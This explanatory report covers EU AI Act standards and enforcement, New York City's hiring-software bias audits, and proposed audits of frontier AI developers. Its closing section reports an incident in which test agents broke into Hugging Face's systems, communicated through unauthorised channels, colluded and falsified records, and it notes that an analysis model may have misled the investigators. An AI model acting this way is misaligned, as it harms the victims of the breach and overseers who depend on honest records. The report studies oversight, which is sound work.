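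Critics object that this system lets private committees settle ethical questions. If a committee decides whether hiring software may select women at 80% of the rate for men, its seemingly technical decision determines how much disadvantage women have to accept. Large companies can afford to send staff to years of meetings, but a charity for disabled jobseekers probably cannot. Voters cannot remove the committee's members, and a vendor that meets the committee's standard gains a legal advantage.

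Defenders of this arrangement reply that elected lawmakers wrote the requirements and the committees only work out how to meet them. The Commission can refuse to recognise a poor standard, and can adopt "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail to produce an adequate one. Authorities can also act against a harmful AI system even if it follows a standard.

These are real safeguards, but they depend on the Commission having the expertise and the will to overrule the committees. When the standards were late, the EU postponed the duties instead of replacing the standards with common specifications. A committee may also avoid the ethical question by telling each vendor to set and justify its own limit. Lawmakers could set the most contentious numbers themselves, such as a minimum selection ratio. They would have to defend the number in public, and it might suit some jobs badly, but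 everyone would know who had chosen it.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Lawmakers added separate duties for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task and include the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission published a code of practice on 10 July 2025 to explain how developers could meet them. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code, with contributions from nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

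Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the underlying duties apply either way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply, while other companies have to show it in their own way and may face closer scrutiny.

The code has less legal force than a harmonised standard. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the amendments, EU lawmakers wrote that such codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. They also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by an implementing act, a kind of binding decision. Only a harmonised standard could give developers that presumption, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models.

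Signatories whose models pose systemic risk agree to have independent outside evaluators test those models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A company does not need outside evaluators if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply with the code, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

Both exceptions are reasonable in principle. Repeating every test after a minor update would waste scarce expertise, and a company cannot hire experts if none are available. But showing that two models are similarly safe requires details of their design as well as benchmark scores, and companies usually have those details only for their own models. The exception for similar models will therefore mostly help established developers that release a series of them. If a company wrongly judges a new model to be similar to the last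 one, it may skip the test that would have revealed the difference.

The company also appoints its evaluators and decides how much risk is acceptable. It must set measurable limits in advance, which makes it harder to relax them when a release is due. It sends the AI Office a report on each model, including any available reports from outside evaluators. The public gets at most a summary, and only when one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

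### Enforcement by the AI Office

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. These evaluations may include access to source code. The Office can also order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model, and can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

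The 2026 amendments also put the Office in charge of many AI products that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and of AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems, it can:

- inspect a company's premises, copy its records and question its staff;
- order access to a system and explanations of how it works;
- appoint independent auditors;
- turn a company's promises into binding commitments;
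- charge a company that refuses to comply up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

An auditor appointed in this way does not depend on the company for repeat business and is backed by a regulator's powers. The Office can recover its costs from a company that has broken the rules and must publish its decisions on fines and commitments. Lawmakers told the Commission to give the Office adequate resources but left the amount to the EU's budget procedure, so the Office may not have enough staff to use its powers fully.

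Under the Act, a company that engages in a banned practice risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The maximum for most other breaches, including those of the high-risk duties, is €15 million or 3%, and for misleading an authority it is €7.5 million or 1%. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized companies. A vendor with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million for selling non-compliant hiring software, while a start-up with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €300,000. The amendments extend the lower maximum to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies, except for banned practices.

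### The delay to the high-risk duties

The European Parliament approved the amendments in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The law firm Steptoe emphasises in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that the amendments did not suspend the duties that already applied.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Original eight bans, including social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
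| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people about AI and labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale |
| Ban on AI for sexual images made without consent and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in Annex III, including hiring tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
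| High-risk products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendments also weakened or moved some duties. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now only have to take measures to support their learning. Machinery will follow its own product law, to which the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements. By August 2027, the Commission must identify where other product laws already protect people at least as well as the AI Act, so that manufacturers can skip the duplicate duties.

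Lawmakers justified the delay by pointing out that the standards were missing and that some countries had not yet set up their supervisory authorities. A company that designed its procedures in early 2026 might have had to redo them when the standards appeared. Providers of biometric systems had a stronger complaint. Without harmonised standards or common specifications, they must use a notified body. The national arrangements for conformity assessment were also late, so some providers might have been legally required to get an assessment that nobody was authorised to carry out.

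This argument is weaker for hiring tools, whose providers assess their own compliance and need no notified body. A vendor can document its data, log its software's decisions and check for bias without a harmonised standard. Lawmakers could have kept these duties on schedule and postponed only those that depended on standards. Instead, job applicants will wait another 16 months for all of them, although discrimination and data protection law still apply.

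In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) criticises the amendments from the opposite position. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and considers the changes mostly cosmetic, since lawmakers postponed the requirements without fixing this. On either view, the delay does little good unless someone uses the extra time, and the standards bodies have already missed two deadlines.

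The delay also enlarges an exemption for older systems. A system already on the market when the high-risk duties take effect is covered only if its design later changes significantly. A vendor that launches a CV-ranking tool in November 2027 could still be selling the same design to private employers in 2030 without ever assessing it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Most vendors will probably want to update their software long before then, but the exemption gives them a reason to keep the changes small, even when a larger change would make the software fairer.

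## New York City's compulsory bias audits of hiring software

New York City has required outside audits of hiring software since July 2023, whereas vendors will assess their own products under the EU's AI Act. According to Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), the city's Local Law 144 was the first law in the world to require companies to carry out and publish bias audits of commercial software. A bias audit tests whether a system's results differ between groups, such as sexes or races.

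### Which tools the law covers

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. This excludes spam filters and spreadsheets. The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and the mayor returned it unsigned.

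New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, consulted on two drafts before its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defined how much assistance counts as substantial. An employer needs an audit only if it relies on the software's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

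This leaves out many tools that can keep someone from getting a job. Suppose an employer's software score counts for 40% of a decision, an interview for 35% and a written test for 25%. The employer needs an audit because the score outweighs each of the other criteria. If it raises the interview to 40% and cuts the test to 20%, it no longer needs one, even though a low score hurts an applicant as much as before.

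The rule also applies only if a computer at least partly determined which information matters or how much weight to give it. If a manager tells the software to reject everyone with a two-year gap in their work history, the employer needs no audit for that filter, even if it removes more mothers than fathers. Because the rule defines a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific position, it does not cover software that searches online profiles for people to invite to apply.

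### What employers have to do

The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor must not work for the employer or vendor, or have a financial interest in either. The rule requires no licence or qualification, and the employer or vendor may choose and pay the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did with theirs.

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. The groups are the two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and the fourteen combinations of the two, such as Asian women. The auditor may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why. The law does not require testing for bias based on age, disability or pregnancy.

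The employer must publish a summary on its website before using the tool. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of applicants, rate and ratio for each group. The employer must also publish the date it began using the tool, and keep all this online for six months after it last uses the tool.

At least ten business days before using such a tool, employers must tell candidates who live in the city that they will use it and which qualifications or characteristics it will assess. A general notice on the employer's website is enough. Candidates may request another selection process, but the department's rule says that employers need not provide one. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) therefore overstates this right when it describes it as a right to "opt out".

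An employer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $500 for the first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, as does each missing notice. An employer that used an unaudited tool on 250 working days could therefore owe up to $374,000, more than three times what the pymetrics audit cost.

The law sets no minimum impact ratio that hiring software must meet. In one of the department's examples of how to do a bias audit, an employer uses software to score applicants for "culture fit". Only 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, so the Asian women's impact ratio is 0.33. The department's rule would not stop the employer from publishing this figure and continuing to use the software.

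Other laws still forbid discrimination, and Local Law 144 preserves candidates' right to sue. Illinois has acted more directly, with amendments to its human rights law that have prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

### Working out an impact ratio

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8, which is exactly the threshold of the four-fifths rule. If the software had advanced one fewer woman, the ratio would have been 0.78, below the threshold.

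With so few applicants, the gap could easily be due to chance. The standard error of the difference between two rates is the square root of p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂, where p is each group's rate and n its number of applicants. Here it is

√(0.5 × 0.5/100 + 0.4 × 0.6/100) = 0.07

The 95% confidence interval is the observed gap of 10 percentage points plus or minus 1.96 standard errors (about 14 points), or roughly −4 to 24 points. In the long run, the software might favour men heavily or women slightly. With 1,000 applicants of each sex and the same selection rates, the interval would be about 6 to 14 points, and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation for the gap. The published ratio would be 0.8 in both cases, and the rule does not require auditors to report an interval.

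The problem is worse for smaller groups. In another of the department's examples, the software selected seven of 17 Native American women, giving a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90.

For tools that score applicants, the impact ratio also may not reflect who gets interviewed. The rule defines a group's scoring rate as the share of its members who score above the median for all applicants, but an employer may interview only the top few. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, and the 20 highest scorers are 16 men and 4 women. The published impact ratio is 1, but if the employer interviews only those 20, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview.

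Selection rates also do not account for qualifications, and equal rates can conflict with other definitions of fairness. Even a precise ratio is therefore only a starting point for deciding whether an employer has discriminated.

### Applicants of unknown sex or race

Many applicants do not state their sex or race. The auditor must report how many such applicants there are but leaves them out of the calculation. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Auditing the Audits* how much including them could change the results.

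Suppose the software selected s of a group's n known applicants, and there are x more applicants whose group is unknown. If all x belonged to this group, its selection rate would be s/(n + x) if the software rejected them all, and (s + x)/(n + x) if it selected them all. Dividing both figures by the rate of the most-selected group gives a lower and an upper bound for the impact ratio.

Now add 50 applicants of unknown sex to the example.

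| Assumption about the 50 applicants | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 40/100 = 40% | 0.80 |
| All women, none selected | 40/150 = 27% | 0.53 |
| All women, all selected | 90/150 = 60% | 1.20 |
| Half women, none of those women selected | 40/125 = 32% | 0.64 |
| Half women, all of those women selected | 65/125 = 52% | 1.04 |

By this method, the women's ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. A ratio above 1 would make women the most-selected group, and the auditor would have to divide the men's rate by the women's rate instead. The method holds the men's rate at 50%, but if some of the 50 were men and changed that rate too, the range would be slightly wider, from about 0.52 to 1.30.

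Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for employers' published audits. The lower bound was below 0.8 for 70% of the impact ratios. They acknowledge that the missing applicants probably do not all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, as in the last two rows of the table, that share fell to 28%.

Even 28% is a worst case, because it assumes that the software rejected every missing member of the group. These figures show how little the published ratios rule out, and cannot show how many tools break the four-fifths rule. If the software treats people who leave the question blank much like everyone else, the published ratio may be nearly right. But outsiders cannot check this, and people who expect discrimination may be more likely to leave the question blank.

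### What the published audits contain

The city keeps no public register of audits, so Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for them. The team, which included staff of the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning organisation, found 44 reports published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The reports contained 116 audits, each covering one tool and, where the report named it, one type of job. Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, the firm behind the criterion audit, produced 56% of the reports.

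In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had earlier found that 96% of the 386 ratios in 13 reports were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible because an audit can include many ratios. A full audit has 23, including three for the most-selected groups, which are 1 by definition. If each of the other 20 had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 56% of audits would have at least one ratio below 0.8.

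For the same reason, the 53% does not mean that half the tools discriminate. An audit makes many comparisons, often between small groups, and the most-selected group may rank first by chance. In the "culture fit" example, one of the top groups consists of four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, three of whom scored above the median.

No comparison of the two sexes alone produced a low ratio. Gerchick and colleagues also looked at each breakdown of results, such as one tool's ratios by race. In 41% of the breakdowns that included a ratio below 0.8, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The rest showed no clear pattern. Chance alone could produce many of these results, but an employer with a low ratio from a large sample would still need to explain it.

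Of the audits, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and several were missing this information for far more applicants than they had it for. Auditors also calculated the impact ratio in different ways, although it is about as simple as an audit criterion can be. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition. One reason was that auditors differed on which groups to consider when choosing the most-selected one.

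The rule normally requires "historical data" from real use of the tool. Auditors can use "test data" if there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant bias audit", a phrase the rule does not define. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which kind the rest used.

At least one auditor invented test data by giving applicants scores from a random number generator. If scores are random, about half of each group will be above the median, so the ratios for large groups will be close to 1 whatever the real tool does. In another audit, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

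Historical data can mislead too, because auditors may pool data from several employers. Suppose one employer's software selects 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women. A second employer uses the same software with a different pass mark, and selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. The second employer's own ratio is 0.6, but the pooled ratio is 0.96. Both employers can publish the pooled ratio, and the second only has to give the auditor its data to do so. An employer that has never used the tool can publish the pooled ratio without providing any data.

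Gerchick and colleagues found apparently identical results for HireVue tools in reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. The rule allows this, but readers could seldom tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the report.

Other basic facts were missing. In 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find the date the employer began using the tool, which the law requires employers to publish. In 62%, they could not identify the job. They found 2024 follow-ups for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, which suggests that some employers had skipped the yearly audit, though a few may have stopped using the tool. Some employers and auditors overwrote the old report by posting the new one at the same web address.

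Companies advertised their results despite these gaps. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. The law sets no pass mark, so an auditor can choose its own. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where most applicants' sex or race was unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool on anything.

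### Employers who publish nothing

Most employers have published no audit. For their 2024 study, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices. Only 18 had posted audit reports, and 13 had posted notices. The documents were in different places on different sites, so a job seeker would have had trouble finding them.

Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of the 500 largest American companies, while an industry report estimates that more than 98% of these companies use software to track applications. Comparing these figures exaggerates how many audits are missing, because some of the software only stores and sorts applications, and some of the companies may not use it for jobs in New York. But very likely more than 2% of the companies use software to screen applicants there.

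Wright and colleagues did not accuse the other employers of breaking the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its software falls within the law's definition. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such software, might give it too little weight for the law to apply, or might be ignoring the law. Outsiders cannot tell which of these is true, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

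This discretion also affects which audits are published. An employer whose draft audit shows a ratio of 0.5 can stop using the tool, or give its score slightly less weight and conclude that the law does not apply. An employer with a ratio of 0.95 loses nothing by publishing. The published ratios may therefore be better than those of hiring software in general.

In a study that Gerchick and colleagues summarise, Groves and colleagues analysed the public comments on the draft rules. They found that industry lobbying had contributed to the narrow definition of a covered tool and to the omission of characteristics such as disability and age.

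Groves and colleagues also interviewed auditors about their work under the law. The auditors said they had trouble getting the data they needed, and worried that the law left so much open to interpretation that dishonest companies could select favourable data or comply in name only.

### Enforcement since 2023

The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this. It had not received a significant number of complaints and would continue its "education-first approach". The lack of complaints is weak evidence that employers were complying, since people who never receive a notice do not know they have anything to complain about.

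In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an examination of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These were unproven, and one company may account for several, but the difference is too large for borderline cases to explain.

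The state's auditors also made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Department staff had not used their own enforcement workbook when they reviewed the audits, and had not consulted the city's technology office, which had helped with the rule.

A more basic weakness is that the department had trouble finding violations where employers disclosed nothing, according to a Comptroller's newsletter reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The 32 companies had all published something. An employer that ignored the law was therefore less likely to attract attention than one that tried to comply and made a mistake. If an employer had a 1% chance of being caught, the maximum penalty of $374,000 for using an unaudited tool for a year would average less than $4,000, probably much less than an audit costs.

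The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, and interview employers or ask for demonstrations of their software where appropriate. Demonstrations could help with null compliance, because an inspector who watches a recruiter at work can see whether the software's score is only one factor among several. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* advises employers to expect stronger enforcement, but the firm sells these audits and benefits if employers believe this.

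The department has become tougher in general in 2026. Its new commissioner, Samuel Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In May, *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026) reported an authorised staff of 561, the highest in the department's history. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* described an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws. In November, the law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department asks.

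It is less clear whether this applies to Local Law 144. In his budget testimony in March and May 2026, Levine listed many cases against delivery apps, restaurant franchises, employment agencies and others, but none under the bias audit law. The department may have settled some cases quietly, but a penalty that nobody hears about does little to persuade other employers. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*, Local Law 25 of 2026, requires a study of how such tools affect employees, which is separate from enforcing the existing law.

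### The value of a public record

The best defence of the law is that it created the first public record of how many people of each race and sex companies' hiring software selects. Companies rarely reveal these figures, and Local Law 144 made some of them do so. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls it the first such law in the country. If the audits had stayed confidential, nobody outside would have learned that an auditor had used random numbers. The state's auditors also discovered how much the department had missed by checking its reviews against the published documents.

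The record is much better evidence about the quality of bias audits than about hiring software. It covers a small group of employers who decided the law applied to them, and many of its figures combine data from several companies or leave out a large share of applicants. A rejected applicant who finds a ratio of 0.75 cannot tell whether it describes the employer that rejected them, nor can a researcher tell whether hiring software became fairer between 2023 and 2024 if the earlier report is no longer available.

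Levine doubts that disclosure can do much for people who have little power over a company. In a speech on pricing based on personal data, published as *Remarks as Prepared* (2026), he argued that years of reliance on privacy policies had failed to protect consumers, and that clear rules work better. He cited the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which made American railways publish their rates but also banned secret discounts for favoured customers. Local Law 144 makes employers publish how their software treats each group but has no comparable ban, so they may carry on as before unless someone sues them under a different law.

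Some of the record's faults would be easy to fix. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcement agency, which would keep them all on one public page. They also recommend that employers leave old audits online, use a standard format that software can read, and identify the version of the tool. Their proposal that audits cover more protected groups would be harder to carry out, because employers would need to collect more sensitive information from applicants, many of whom already decline to give their race or sex.

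A register would still omit employers who decide that the law does not apply to them. The EU's AI Act partly addresses this by requiring a provider that claims an exemption to record its reasons. If New York required a similar statement from employers who use screening software without an audit, the department would at least have a list of companies to visit.

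## Outside audits of the companies building the most capable models

New York's bias audits examine one hiring tool at a time. An audit of a frontier developer has to cover the whole company, because stolen weights and models used only internally can cause serious harm even if the finished product is safe.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software when hundreds of AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. An auditor who examined only the products OpenAI sells would not have seen that model. OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were responsible, according to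 The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

Brundage and colleagues point out that developers keep many versions of their models, including research models, versions for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A company may also protect its public service well but leave the servers that store its models' weights exposed. Thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

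### What a frontier audit would cover

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that auditors of frontier AI developers verify the companies' claims about safety and security and evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks depend on deep but secure access to unpublished company information. The proposal defines frontier AI as general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best. It is mainly for companies that keep their model weights private, since published weights raise different problems of access and control.

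The auditor would look at four kinds of risk. Brundage and colleagues also compared how far existing rules covered each of them.

| Risk | Example | Companies' own policies | California and New York laws | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | A criminal uses a model to carry out a cyberattack | Partly | Partly | Fully |
| Unintended behaviour | An agent permanently deletes a customer's files | Partly | Partly | Fully |
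| Information security | A thief copies the weights | Fully | Fully | Fully |
| Emergent social phenomena | A user becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot | Partly | Not at all | Partly |

To test whether the list was complete, they checked it against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI. The four categories covered every incident except those that did not involve frontier systems or did not cause very significant harm. The list deliberately leaves out slower social changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI. A company could therefore get an entirely favourable audit even if its products were putting large numbers of people out of work.

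### The four AI Assurance Levels

An audit's conclusion is hard to use unless readers know how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this. The level describes confidence in the conclusion, favorable or not, so an auditor could have very high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Time | Access | Still taken on trust |
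|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a system, with filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company says, including that staff follow the documents |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use, decisions and past incidents; interviews across the company | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
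| AAL-3, high | Several years, with continuous monitoring | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works, the hardware is sound and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records, tests of the hardware itself and unannounced inspections by several separate teams | That nobody has found an entirely new way to cheat or a flaw in well-studied cryptography |

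Suppose a company says it has never trained a model more capable than the one it sells. At AAL-1, the auditor mostly has to accept a written statement. At AAL-2, the auditor can compare the statement with records of computing use and a sample of training logs, but will miss a training run that the company left out of the records. At AAL-3, the auditor has a full account of what the company's processors were doing, so a large secret run should show up as unexplained computing time. At AAL-4, the auditor also checks whether anyone has tampered with the processors or the software that reports on them.

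The requirements for auditors also rise with each level. A single small team that discloses its conflicts of interest can carry out an AAL-1 audit. At AAL-2, the auditor should be accredited, should not depend on one client for most of its income, and should observe cooling-off periods. At AAL-3, someone other than the company has to fund the audit, which would rule out how most companies now pay for audits.

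In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable. They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways of protecting trade secrets. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with large investments, and they called both dates uncertain. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, such as those that in the past year had produced a model no more than three months behind the best.

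They also estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels several million dollars a year.

Many of the proposal's co-authors have an interest in seeing it adopted. The dozens of co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI systems or companies. The proposal classes METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from its models as one of the first AAL-1 audits, and three of the co-authors work at METR. These interests do not make the scheme wrong, and its descriptions of what each level cannot detect are unusually frank. But no standards body has adopted the scheme, so only the auditor judges whether an audit has reached AAL-2.

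Each level also combines time, access, scope and independence in one number. This works if all four improve together, but an outside examination can be thorough in one respect and very limited in another, as METR's work at OpenAI shows.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI invited METR to examine how its agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published their report on 26 August 2026, the same day OpenAI published its own.

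The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them only for testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What reasons did they give themselves, and how did these change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

The first six questions resembled ones METR had earlier proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the last. OpenAI also set the period, 26 June to 13 July, though almost all the evidence came from 7 July onwards. The company had said publicly that agents were using unauthorised ways to communicate during training as early as May, and that they continued to compromise its systems after 13 July. The investigation did not cover either of these, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the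 security breach, or the quality of its internal investigation and planned repairs.

The original plan was for two days on site. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out the limits of this selection, and OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more data. They eventually had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

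This let them test whether the evidence was complete. They picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. They still had to accept OpenAI's word that it had not redacted the transcripts, although they saw no sign that it had.

The agents had falsified some of the evidence, which is an unusual weakness. Wijk and colleagues found deliberately false entries in about 7% of the transcripts. These were all small experiments and easy to spot, but a successful forgery might be undetectable.

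The investigators could not query the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just taken part in a break-in, but it meant that nobody outside the company could test whether the model would do the same again, or something worse.

The investigators also had far too much material to read, with many transcripts running to millions of tokens, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis, using GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the incident had run on the same model. It made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues could not rule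 out that it had misled them on purpose. *Who Audits Whom* gives a score of 0 on its scale for shared technology when an audit uses the same model as the system it examines.

### How independent the investigation was

METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. The investigators used about $400,000 worth, which is within the range Brundage and colleagues gave for the cost of a whole AAL-1 audit.

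OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. The private version had more than a hundred direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They kept one useful safeguard, a statement at the front of the report about whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an explanation in the text. According to that statement, it had not.

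OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis and tone as well as correcting mistakes. They acknowledged knowing that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and said this had affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. Few auditors admit to this kind of pressure, which can affect even unpaid investigators if they need the company's permission to return.

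The investigation falls short of assurance level AAL-1. An AAL-1 auditor normally has at least a few weeks and can send inputs to several versions of the system, but METR had six days and could not query the main model. METR also learned little about the organisation, because OpenAI's safeguards and decisions were out of scope.

However, the evidence about what the agents did was better than AAL-1 requires. The investigators worked from raw records and checked how complete they were, whereas an AAL-1 auditor would have relied heavily on the company's account. Readers can be fairly confident that many agents worked together and that the research model was the main one involved, but they can conclude almost nothing about whether OpenAI could prevent another incident.

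It was also an investigation rather than an audit, since there were no criteria for OpenAI to pass or fail. METR's own standard for a full investigation is much more demanding. According to The Decoder, it would require that outside researchers be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour and search the training data for its causes, which could take weeks or months. This narrower investigation established basic facts sooner, as METR had accepted such investigations could.

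Wijk and colleagues called the exercise an excellent precedent. It is a good precedent for sharing raw evidence with outsiders and letting them come back for more when the first batch is inadequate. But its terms set a poor precedent, because a company with more to hide could copy them exactly while choosing an even shorter period and leaving out the awkward questions, and still describe the result as independent.

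### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord in which the six companies promised to hire an outside auditor. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Unlike the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, the accord includes Meta but not Microsoft or Amazon.

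The accord has four parts: technical controls on the most capable models, an internal team to monitor them, independent audits, and board oversight. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the accord leaves room for later federal legislation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms less favorably, as an instruction to companies to press ahead and police themselves.

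The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on some, which Stan lists. By 31 December, each company is to form its monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" for an independent board committee to have met by then to review compliance.

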